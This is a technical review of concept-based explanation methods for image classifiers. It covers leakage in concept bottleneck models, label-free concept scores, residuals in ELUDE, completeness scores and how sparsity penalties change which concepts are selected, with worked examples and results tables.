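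The preference for simple properties depended on the network's architecture and its task. When trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. These images were synthetic, but Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and others of ResNets trained on ImageNet, which found that simpler features tended to be learned earlier and to matter more to the network's decisions. An explanation made up of simple concepts could accurately describe such a network.

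In another experiment, they trained new classifiers on the features of an already trained network, using a label that the easy and the hard property predicted equally well. When both properties predicted it strongly, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Similarly, if nearly all the toilets in the training photos for a toilet concept classifier are in white-tiled rooms, the classifier's score may mostly reflect how well the network represents white tiles.

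## What changes when learned concept scores replace human labels?

In the UFO experiments, explanations built from learned concept scores showed less preference for frequent, large and learnable concepts than explanations built from human labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues conjecture that this is because the scores carry information the labels lack. Leakage is any information in a score beyond whether the concept is present. UFO did not measure leakage in its scores, but later work has measured it in concept bottleneck models, and simple algebra shows how much leakage is possible.

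### A clock score in rooms without clocks

Suppose a clock classifier gives photos of kitchens an average probability of 0.2 and photos of offices 0.1, although none of the photos contains a clock. Perhaps it responds to plates on the wall. The label "clock" is 0 for every photo, so a regression on labels can't use it. If the regression uses the classifier's scores instead, "clock" may appear in the explanation as evidence for "kitchen".

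Let q be the share of images that the network assigns to the target class, m₁ the average score in those images and m₀ the average score in the others. The covariance between the score s and the network's answer Y is then

Cov(s, Y) = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀).

The concept's base rate does not appear in the formula for the covariance. If kitchens and offices are equally common and the mean clock score is 0.1 higher in kitchens, the score's covariance with the answer "kitchen" is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The clock label would have the same covariance if clocks were 10 percentage points more frequent in kitchens than in offices.

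The base rate can still have an indirect effect when the scores are probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, its average probability equals the base rate p, and the variance of its probabilities is at most p(1 − p). Raw scores have no such limit, so an ordinary sparse regression should favour frequent concepts more when it uses probabilities than when it uses raw scores. UFO found this order when explanations had to match all outputs. However, UFO keeps the concepts with the largest weights, which favours scores that hardly vary and may therefore favour rare concepts, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone what produced the result.

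Learnability matters less for a similar reason. The network computes its output from its features, so if the features barely reflect a concept, its human label will often correlate only weakly with the output. But a learned score is a function of the features, even when it tracks the concept badly. If a mirror classifier fails to find mirrors, its score still varies with something, such as tiles or brightness, which may help separate bathrooms from bedrooms. UFO's plots compare the six settings with each other, not with the pool of candidates, so they are evidence that the preference for learnable concepts is weaker, but not that it is reversed.

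The concept lists in UFO's supplement seem to show leakage. They give eight concepts for each of 20 scene classes, from the setting closest to Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which uses probabilities. "Coffee maker" appears in 11 of the 20 lists, including those for crosswalk, highway, street and skyscraper. Nearly all photos lack a coffee maker, so its absence is poor evidence for a highway, but a coffee-maker score could easily distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. The same effect of small input ranges on weights could also explain why the concept appears in these lists.

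### Many sets of names for one output

Write the map from features to scores as a matrix B with K rows, one for each selected concept, and the map from scores to outputs as a matrix W with K columns. For raw scores, the explanation's output, apart from constants, is

W B f(x).

The product WB is a single linear map of rank at most K, which means that the output depends on at most K independent combinations of the features. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

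(W R⁻¹)(R B) = W B.

The scores and the weights can therefore change together without changing the output. For example, suppose the network's "kitchen" output exceeds its "office" output by 3f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are two features. All three explanations below reproduce this difference exactly.

| Clock score | Lamp score | Explanation of kitchen minus office |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ + f₂ | f₁ − f₂ | 2 × clock + 1 × lamp |
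| f₁ − f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 1 × clock + 2 × lamp |
| 3f₁ + f₂ | f₂ | 1 × clock + 0 × lamp |

Clocks matter more than lamps in the first row and less in the second, and in the third row lamps don't matter at all. UFO's output-matching term, L_mimic, has the same value for all three rows, so only the alignment term, L_align, can distinguish them.

If alignment has almost no weight, the choice of names is almost arbitrary. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 32 names from a list of 100, and with freely trained scores each choice could match the output equally well. This argument is exact only for raw scores, because with probabilities the logistic function comes between the two maps and scores can't be exchanged as freely.

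### Tying a score to its name

Giving alignment more weight moves each score towards the best linear predictor of its label. This works least well for rare concepts. UFO accepted concepts with only 20 positive images, and its network had 512 features. With so few positives relative to features, many directions can often separate the images with the concept from those without it. The alignment term then differs little between these directions, and training can arrive at the one that most improves the output match. This may be another reason score-based explanations select rare concepts more readily.

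A second option is to train the concept classifiers first, freeze them, and fit only the weights from scores to outputs. The three explanations in the table are then no longer interchangeable. For a given set of concepts, the weights are unique unless one score is an exact combination of the others. Each concept name now refers to a particular classifier's output, including its mistakes. But the clock score still separates kitchens from offices, so freezing the classifiers doesn't remove leakage.

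Binarising the scores removes more of this extra information. With a cut-off of 0.5, both the kitchen's 0.2 and the office's 0.1 become 0. Each concept can then carry at most one bit, and the entropy limit that disadvantages rare labels applies again, so the preference for frequent concepts should return. But systematic errors remain. If a toilet classifier gives a 1 to every white-tiled bathroom, the binary score labelled "toilet" indicates bathrooms.

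### A bird classifier and its own concept labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues used ELUDE to test how well concept labels explain the output of a concept bottleneck model, whose final answer depends only on learned concept scores. They used a jointly trained model from Koh and colleagues that classifies CUB photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes. In joint training, the model learns the attributes and the species at the same time, which rewards storing information about the species in the attribute scores.

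A sparse linear classifier trained on the true attribute labels reproduced only 29.4 per cent of the model's answers. Adding a residual of rank 8, meaning eight learned combinations of the model's 112 attribute scores, raised the figure above 80 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 16 dimensions instead of 8.) The information missing from the true labels was therefore in the scores named after the same attributes.

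The researchers also compared the weights in the label-based explanation with those in the model's own final layer. For each species, they listed the ten most heavily weighted attributes from each. The two lists shared two attributes on average. Two random sets of ten from the 112 attributes would share 0.9 on average, so the agreement was better than chance but poor. Some of the disagreement may come from correlated attributes or from comparing weights on inputs with different scales.

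Ramaswamy and colleagues hypothesize that the attribute scores encode additional information because training trades off predicting attributes against predicting species. They cite Koh and colleagues' observation that accuracy dropped significantly when the scores passed through a logistic function. Some directions in a rank-4 residual also aligned with single species, such as the rock wren and the scissor-tailed flycatcher. The label-based explanation had recovered none of the model's answers for those species.

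The 29.4 per cent probably reflects more than leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on the true CUB attributes identified the species with 100 per cent accuracy. That is hard to achieve unless all birds of a species have essentially the same labels, as they do after Koh and colleagues' majority vote. ELUDE's much lower figure suggests that it used the noisier labels of individual photographs, in which case annotation errors account for part of the gap. The sparsity penalty and the small number of fitting images, about 17 per species, may account for more of it.

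The labels explained 26.6 per cent of the answers of an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds, 2.8 points less than for the bottleneck model. The researchers conclude that the ordinary network relies less on the attributes. But the test split had about 1,160 photos, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. The residuals differ more clearly, since the ordinary network needed a rank of 32 to exceed 80 per cent and the bottleneck model needed 8. This may only mean that 112 trained attribute scores are easier to compress than the ordinary network's features.

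### How researchers came to measure leakage

In 2020, Koh and colleagues saw a symptom of leakage: some weakly supervised bottleneck models gave worse answers when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. Several groups described leakage in 2021, including Margeloiu and colleagues in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. Parisini and colleagues credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with finding that models leak to a similar degree when the concept scores are frozen before the final layer is trained.

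An early test was to predict the class from concepts known to be irrelevant to it. If the learned scores predict the class anyway, they must contain other information, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole list of concepts. It ranks them by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. It then trains two classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the learned scores. The gap between their F₁ scores, a measure of classification accuracy, estimates the leakage. In the paper's illustration, a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male".

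*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two kinds of model from 2022 that took opposite approaches. Hard bottleneck models binarise the concept predictions before using them. Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector, which raises accuracy but leaves more room for leakage. Havasi and colleagues (2022), among others, added unlabelled channels to hold information that the concepts lack.

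Parisini and colleagues define leakage in terms of mutual information, I, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For concept i, with label c_i and learned score ĉ_i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y) ] / H(y) ),

where y is the class and H(y) its entropy. A CTL of 0.05 means that the score reveals an extra 5 per cent of the information needed to identify the class. With 200 equally common classes, that would be about 0.4 bits per concept. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. To apply CTL to an explanation of a trained network, one would use the network's answer as y.

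Leakage can have no visible effect on ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy, then replaced all concept scores with the true labels. The last column shows how far accuracy then fell below that of a final layer trained on the true labels. λ is the weight on concept accuracy in training.

| Artificial dataset | Concept scores | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Loss with true labels |
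|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

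The last model detected every concept correctly, but its final layer also depended on how scores differed among inputs where a concept was present, and among inputs where it was absent. Anyone who interpreted its weights as reflecting only whether concepts were present would have been badly misled.

CTL correlated with this loss in all eight tests, with coefficients from 0.49 on skin-lesion images to 0.84 on one version of 3dshapes. On CUB the coefficient was 0.72. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, which they tested mainly on synthetic data. They found that the measure's stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

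In Parisini and colleagues' bottleneck models, stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never to zero, and the lowest leakage was higher for raw scores than for probabilities. When the supervision weight λ was above about 10, task accuracy fell or leakage rose again. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9.

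Both of these conditions are common in concept-based explanations. UFO uses a linear final map and allows only 16 or 32 concepts, which will often be too few to account for the output. If it trains the scores jointly, this limit may push extra information into the remaining concepts' scores. This is an inference from bottleneck models, since Parisini and colleagues did not study explanations of already-trained networks.

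Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in hard models. They treat this as true by construction, because the concept classifiers are trained without the task labels and pass on only binary values. But this is true only if the classifiers make few systematic errors. The toilet classifier that responds to white tiles would have a positive CTL even with binary outputs.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four kinds of bottleneck model, with one training run for each.

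| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concept scores wouldn't help its predictions. Its low leakage score is therefore not a reason to prefer it. A low score is reassuring only if the model's predictions depend on the concept scores.

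### Random names that work

Models such as CLIP represent images and text as vectors in the same space. The cosine similarity between a photo's vector and the vector for the word "clock" can therefore serve as a clock score without human labels. Apart from a scaling factor, this score is a weighted sum of the photo's features, and the weights come from the text, even when the text is meaningless.

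Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concept names with random strings such as "mdacdbud" and, in a separate test, with terms from Roman law. Linear bottleneck models still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes. A photo's explanation could then consist of "jurisprudentes" and "handle". Tapli and colleagues attribute this accuracy to two linear maps collapsing into one, which lets the final layer act as an ordinary classifier on the image features.

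Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, drew the concept directions at random instead of using text. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with the same number of named concepts, taken from Broden and other sources, were only slightly more accurate.

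They also prove that random directions can reproduce the network's output exactly under certain conditions. Suppose the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that f(x) = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a list z of m numbers. A random matrix P with K rows turns them into scores c = PUz. If K is at least m, then

f(x) = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. The final layer can recover all the features from the meaningless scores and then apply the network's own weights. Real features lie in such a subspace only approximately. The requirement is also stricter than for freely trained scores, which need only as many directions as there are outputs. Fixed random directions should therefore do much worse in an explanation with very few concepts.

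Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of how well concepts reproduce a network's output, using concepts that algorithms derive without labels. One measure trains a small neural network to turn concept scores back into the original features. With random concepts, the small network reproduced the original network's top answer for 97.6 per cent of images, while a fixed weighted sum of the same kind of concepts did so for 1.3 per cent. With the original network's own class directions as the concepts, the small network's figure was only 9.0 per cent. Its score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the concepts, whether it is high or low.

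Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores contain the concepts they are named after, using artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared two ways of predicting an image's class, out of 36, from its concept scores. One used a final layer trained on the scores, and the other used the rule that gives the correct class from the true concepts, such as "red, striped and square means class 7".

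| Labels used to train the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| true labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer solves the task almost perfectly in every row, even the one where the correct rule is barely better than guessing (2.8 per cent). The 85 per cent concept accuracy in that row is less impressive than it looks, because most concepts are probably absent from any given image. If the classes are all the combinations of three properties, there must be at least ten concepts, of which each image has three, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would be right at least 70 per cent of the time.

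Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic errors do not cancel out if they correlate with the network's features, as when a labelling model reports a boat wherever there is water. Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, was trained on natural photographs and may have done unusually badly on geometric shapes. The result shows that the task score can be perfect even when the concept scores are nearly useless, but not how often this happens with ordinary photos.

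Binary labels do not prevent leakage if the labelling procedure reveals the class. VLG-CBM, a bottleneck method that labels its training images with Grounding DINO, looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which the concept was assigned. Any detection therefore narrows down the class, whatever the concept's name. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces all the names with random text and shows examples in which the model still predicts correctly from only one or two concepts. So an explanation that uses few concepts can be as uninformative as one that uses many. Searching for every concept in every image removes this source of leakage.

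Tapli and colleagues propose a different remedy for the linear collapse. They insert a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers in the map from features to concept scores. They say accuracy then reflects how relevant the concepts are. The change prevents the two maps from combining into one linear map, but it may not stop all of the leakage. They train the new map to match the similarity scores of a vision-language model, which are weighted sums of that model's image features. If it matches them closely and the text vectors point in enough different directions, the final layer could recover those features from the scores for nonsense words, just as it can from random directions.

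## What happens to the information that no label covers?

An explanation built from human labels avoids the leakage that learned scores allow. But networks also respond to things nobody has labelled, and leaving those out of the explanation changes the weights of the labelled concepts.

### A large weight on an unused concept

Suppose a network answers "bowling alley" exactly when a photo shows polished lanes. The probe dataset has a label for balls but none for lanes. Lanes appear in 80 per cent of the photos with a ball and in 10 per cent of those without one. A linear regression of the network's answer on the ball label alone gives "ball" a weight of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Adding a label for lanes to the regression gives "lanes" a weight of 1 and reduces the weight of "ball" to zero.

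In general, let A be the labelled concept and B the unlabelled feature, and suppose the network's output is αA + βB. Regression on A alone then gives it the weight

α + β [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)].

The second term is the effect of the missing label, and it can even reverse the sign of the weight. If balls lowered the output by 0.3 and lanes raised it by 1, "ball" would still get a weight of +0.4. Collecting more photos doesn't help, because the error comes from the vocabulary. With logistic regression, which the bedroom formula uses, the original figures would give "ball" a weight of 3.6 before any penalty, nearly as large as the 4.2 for "bed".

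### Labels first, features second

ELUDE adds a residual to the labels to account for what they miss. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit it in two steps. They first train the sparse regression on the concept labels, with weights W_A. They then freeze those weights and train a second linear map on the network's features f(x), so that the sum

W_A A(x) + Q P f(x)

predicts the network's answer as well as possible. P reduces the 512 features to r numbers, and Q turns those r numbers into a score for each class. The number r is the rank of the residual, and keeping it small leaves fewer directions for a person to interpret.

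The training order matters because the network's last layer is already a linear map on the same features. If the label part and the residual were trained together without a limit on the rank, the residual could copy that layer and make the prediction without the labels. Training the label part first lets the labels account for as much of the prediction as they can.

The cost is that labelled concepts keep credit that belongs to unlabelled ones. In the bowling example, the first step produces 0.1 + 0.7A. The second step then has to supply the difference between this and B, which is

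B − 0.7A − 0.1.

If the features encode both balls and lanes, a residual of rank 1 can make the explanation reproduce every answer while it still lists "ball" at +0.7. The residual contains the −0.7 that cancels this weight, so the list of labels doesn't show it. Refitting the label weights afterwards would change nothing, because this residual gives the right output only when "ball" is weighted at +0.7.

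Any weight w on "ball" would match the output equally well when combined with the residual B − wA, so the match can't determine w. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest looking at the images that activate each residual direction, labelling what they show, and adding those labels to the vocabulary. That would solve the problem here if someone recognised the lanes.

The residual r in Interpretable Basis Decomposition comes from the network's weights rather than its outputs. Zhou and colleagues can therefore split the class score for an image exactly into a contribution from each concept, a contribution from r, and a constant. For one photo of a topiary garden, hedge contributed 21.0 per cent, palm 7.6 per cent, five other concepts smaller amounts, and the residual 46.0 per cent.

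This residual has no limit on its rank. Each class has its own leftover vector, with as many dimensions as the features, whereas ELUDE uses the same few directions for all classes. The decomposition is exact, but it can still credit the wrong concept. For example, if the network used only a "lanes" direction, and the "ball" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it, the decomposition would give "ball" a coefficient of 0.7 (for vectors of length 1) and leave the rest in r.

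### The Places365 results

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to the Places365 network at three levels of detail, using ADE20k as the probe dataset. The table's last column gives the ceiling, the share of the network's answers that a linear layer trained on all its features could reproduce. The ceiling for 365 scenes comes from *Overlooked Factors*.

| Outputs | Explanation | Answers matched | Ceiling |
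|---|---|---|---|
| indoor or outdoor | 6 concepts | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 scene groups | 29 concepts | 46.2% | 78.0% |
| 16 scene groups | 29 concepts, residual of rank 4 | over 70% | 78.0% |
| 16 scene groups | 29 concepts, residual of rank 8 | over 75% | 78.0% |
| 365 scenes | concepts, residual of rank 32 | over 65% | 75.7% |
| 365 scenes | concepts, residual of rank 64 | over 70% | 75.7% |

For indoor and outdoor scenes, the concepts with positive weights favour "outdoor" and include sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87). Floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) have negative weights, which favour "indoor". With 16 groups, adding four unnamed directions to 29 named concepts improves the result by at least 24 percentage points.

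The label-only explanation did worst on the full set of scenes. The network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each on ADE20k, and the explanation never predicted 46 of them, including arcades and hotel exteriors. It recovered more than 80 per cent of the network's answers for only eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. Most of these scenes have distinctive furniture or objects that ADE20k labels well.

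Ramaswamy and colleagues choose the rank by finding the smallest rank at which the features alone can mimic the network, then subtracting the number of concepts with non-zero weights. For the 16 groups this gives 32 − 29 = 3, which they round to a nearby power of two. The subtraction assumes that each labelled concept replaces one direction of the features. They argue that the sparsity penalty encourages the selected concepts to be independent, which makes the assumption more plausible.

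But the 32 is hard to reconcile with the algebra. A linear map that produces 16 scores has a rank of at most 16, however many intermediate numbers it uses. A residual with 32 intermediate numbers may be easier to train, but it can't express anything that one with 16 couldn't. With 16 in place of 32, the rule would give a negative rank. Recovery levelled off at about rank 8, which is a better reason for the choice.

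At ranks 1 and 2, the images that most activated the extra directions had no recognisable theme. At rank 4, one direction responded to castle-like buildings and another separated out people eating. At rank 8, directions for shop windows and golf courses appeared. Shop windows are plausible evidence for a shop, but a direction that picks out golf courses only identifies the scene, without showing how the network recognises it.

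Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output. The residual's heatmaps overlapped less with labelled objects than the whole network's did (an average IoU of 6.5 per cent against 8.8), and often highlighted the edges of the image. The researchers infer from this that the residual covers context that the labels miss. The exceptions to this lower overlap were mostly background concepts such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling, which are among the concepts the label part uses most. The residual may be correcting their weights, as it did for "ball".

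The directions carried over to some extent between tasks. The researchers split the 365-scene network into separate classifiers, one for each scene group, and kept 14 of them. The directions learned for the 16 groups explained these classifiers better than random directions did, though not as well as directions learned for each classifier. So the residual captures information about the network's features that is useful for more than one set of outputs. But Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against treating a low-rank residual as proof that a model is interpretable enough.

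### Why the ceiling is below 100 per cent

The retrained last layer falls short of the original because it has to learn its weights from the probe images and the network's outputs for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured a ceiling for a bottleneck model on CUB, as well as the two Places365 ceilings given earlier. The last column below is calculated from the layer and dataset sizes, assuming that 60 per cent of the images in each dataset were used for fitting.

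| Probe images | Network | Ceiling | Weights to learn per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | concept bottleneck model, 200 species | 89.3% | 6.5 |
| ADE20k | Places365, 365 scenes | 75.7% | 15.8 |
| Pascal | Places365, 365 scenes | 63.7% | 30.9 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the ceiling as a measure of how similar the probe images are to the training images. CUB has the highest ceiling, and its probe images come from the same collection the bottleneck model was trained on. But the ceilings also fall as the number of weights per image rises, so a shortage of data could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the 16-group layer has only 0.7 weights per image and its ceiling is still just 78.0 per cent. If those 16 answers came from grouping the network's 365 answers, a linear layer with 16 outputs might be unable to reproduce them exactly.

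They call the ceiling a strict upper bound, but it applies only to explanations that learn from the network's final answers. The raw output for each class is a weighted sum of 512 features plus a constant. With the raw outputs for 513 images whose features vary enough, one could solve for the last layer exactly, and the match would be 100 per cent on any dataset.

The ceiling is still useful for interpreting ELUDE's results, because ELUDE learns from final answers. The 46.2 per cent for 16 groups is 59 per cent of the ceiling, which is what the features achieved under the same conditions. For the CUB bottleneck model, the labels matched 29.4 per cent of the answers, about a third of its ceiling.

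### How complete is a set of concepts?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a single score for how much of a network's performance a set of concepts preserves. They compute a score for each concept from the features, train a map g that turns those concept scores back into features, and pass the result through the upper part of the network. The completeness score is

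η = (accuracy from the concept scores − a_r) / (accuracy of the network − a_r),

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they do no better than chance. Accuracy here refers to the true classes, so the score doesn't check whether the concepts reproduce the network's mistakes.

The completeness score, η, can jump from 0 to 1 when a single concept is added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is whether an odd number of m independent concepts are present, each of which appears in half of the inputs. η is 1 when all m concepts are included but 0 when any one is missing, because the rest carry no information about the answer. A low score can therefore result from a single missing label, even when the other concepts matter.

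A high score can also be misleading. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula for the accuracy term when both the concept c and the network's answer h are either −1 or +1:

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| P(c = ℓ).

In the bowling example, half the photos contain balls and the target is the network's own answers. The average answer is 0.6 with a ball and −0.8 without one, so the presence of a ball predicts the answers with 85 per cent accuracy, and η is 0.7. The ball concept therefore accounts for 70 per cent of the network's performance above chance, even though the network doesn't use it at all.

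Rare classes inflate the score further if a_r stays at 50 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the photos show a ball, the network answers "bowling alley" for 13.5 per cent of all photos. Always answering "no" then matches the network 86.5 per cent of the time and gets an η of 0.73 without using any concepts. Setting a_r to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer would fix this.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, which average a concept's contribution to completeness over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose that balls again appear in half the photos and that lanes now have a label too. "Lanes" gets 0.65 and "ball" gets 0.35. "Ball" gets some credit because it raises completeness when it is added first, although the regression gave it zero once lanes were labelled. Because Shapley values measure how useful a concept is for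 prediction, they don't show how much the network uses it.

The map g also matters. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units for g. Kumar and Ahuja later showed, using random concepts, how much such a network can recover from meaningless scores.

### Does the residual take over?

A residual can make up for missing labels by carrying information that the labelled concepts leave out. However, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) describes how a residual may also encode the labelled concepts a second time, so that the final layer relies on this copy instead of the concepts themselves.

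Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained network into a bottleneck model by projecting its features onto concept vectors and fitting a sparse linear classifier to the projections. They then freeze this classifier and add a linear residual on the original features. This is the same order as in ELUDE, but without a limit on the rank. The table gives the models' accuracy in predicting the true classes.

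| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

The recovery in the last column is weak evidence about the concepts, because both parts are linear in the same features. Their sum is an ordinary linear classifier, and the residual can cancel any mistake in the concept part. The middle column is more informative. On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops by 18 points with the 170 concepts, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary can't distinguish the finer classes.

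They report that the residual changed predictions only when the concept part was wrong, and didn't change the concept part's confident predictions. This suggests that the residual didn't take over, though they add that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The result doesn't show that the concept weights are right, because the concept part was trained to predict as much as it could by itself.

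Another test is to correct the predicted concepts and see whether the answers improve. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a residual to post-hoc models that had responded poorly to corrections. Accuracy rose slightly, but the models' response to corrections did not change significantly. One would expect this when the residual is simply added to the output, because correcting a concept does not change the residual.

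*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures reliance on the residual directly. It replaces the residual's values with ones that don't depend on the image, for example by averaging over the training images. The share of predictions that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residuals, and adding a penalty for changed predictions reduced that reliance. With 1,000 test images, the paper's bound gives the score a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way, not the 2 points in its worked example.

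A score can be low even when no labels are missing. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, the two labels determine it completely, but a linear layer can't compute it from them. Debot and Marra point out that such a model must use its residual to compensate for the simplicity of the concept part. ELUDE and most of the other methods discussed here use linear layers for readability, so their residuals may include such combinations of labelled concepts.

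A high score also does not show that the network uses the named concepts. In the bowling example where half the photos contain balls, removing ELUDE's residual leaves a formula that predicts "bowling alley" whenever there is a ball. This formula agrees with the full explanation on 85 per cent of the photos, even though the network does not use balls.

Training can make the residual less likely to take over from the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off the whole residual during training, so the model sometimes has to predict without it. The residual then mainly helped with classes that the concepts couldn't predict.

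Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how the size of the residual affects takeover. They cut the vocabulary from 112 concepts to 22 for CUB, and from 85 to 9 for AwA2, a collection of animal photos in 50 classes. Their model learns how the residual varies with the concepts, so correcting a concept also updates the residual. One version adds a training term that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected.

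| Accuracy before any correction | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| binary concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| with a residual of 20 dimensions | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| with the residual and the extra training term | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| linear classifier on the true concept labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On AwA2, the models with a residual are more accurate than a linear classifier given the correct values of all nine concepts, which means many of their correct answers must depend on the residual. This dependence is unavoidable with so few concepts.

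Marcou and colleagues observed takeover on CUB when they enlarged the residual. Without the extra training term, correcting the concepts still improved a model with 20 residual dimensions but hardly changed the accuracy of one with 500. With the term, both sizes responded strongly to corrections. All four models detected the concepts about equally well, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed that the final layer of the 500-dimension model trained without the term had stopped relying on them.

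The improvement after corrections partly reflects CUB's species-level labels. The 22 true labels alone identify the species 84.9 per cent of the time, so correcting a concept can give the model information that isn't visible in the photo.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model that responds to corrections will often need some information beyond its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign. The argument is reasonable for someone building a new model, who can train it to respond to corrections. But an explanation of an existing network has to describe what the network already relies on, and training the explanation to depend more on the labelled concepts could make it less accurate.

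## How do limits on the number of concepts and correlations among them change the selection?

Explanation methods limit the number of concepts in different ways, and the choice of limit changes which concepts they select, even for the same network and images. Correlated concepts make the selection less predictable, because a method that can select only a few may keep one concept and drop a correlated one that would have worked almost as well.

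### Three constraints on the same weights

Suppose a method explains three classes with four concepts, and the best weights without any limit are as follows.

| Concept | bedroom | kitchen | street | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| stove | 0 | +2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| sky | −1.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 | 8.5 |
| wall | +1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the concepts are uncorrelated and on the same scale, so dropping one doesn't change the weights of the others. Each explanation may keep two concepts.

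ELUDE applies an L1 penalty to each class separately. Under these assumptions, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, so each class keeps the two weights with the largest absolute values. Bedroom keeps bed and sky, kitchen keeps stove and sky, and street keeps sky and wall.

UFO's group penalty adds up each concept's squared weights over all classes, as in the last column, and shrinks the weights of every concept outside the top K. All three classes would therefore keep sky and wall. Bed has the largest weight for "bedroom" but drops out because no other class uses it. A group penalty favours concepts that are moderately useful for many classes over concepts that are decisive for one, but it leaves the reader only two concepts to look for in a photo, instead of four with separate penalties.

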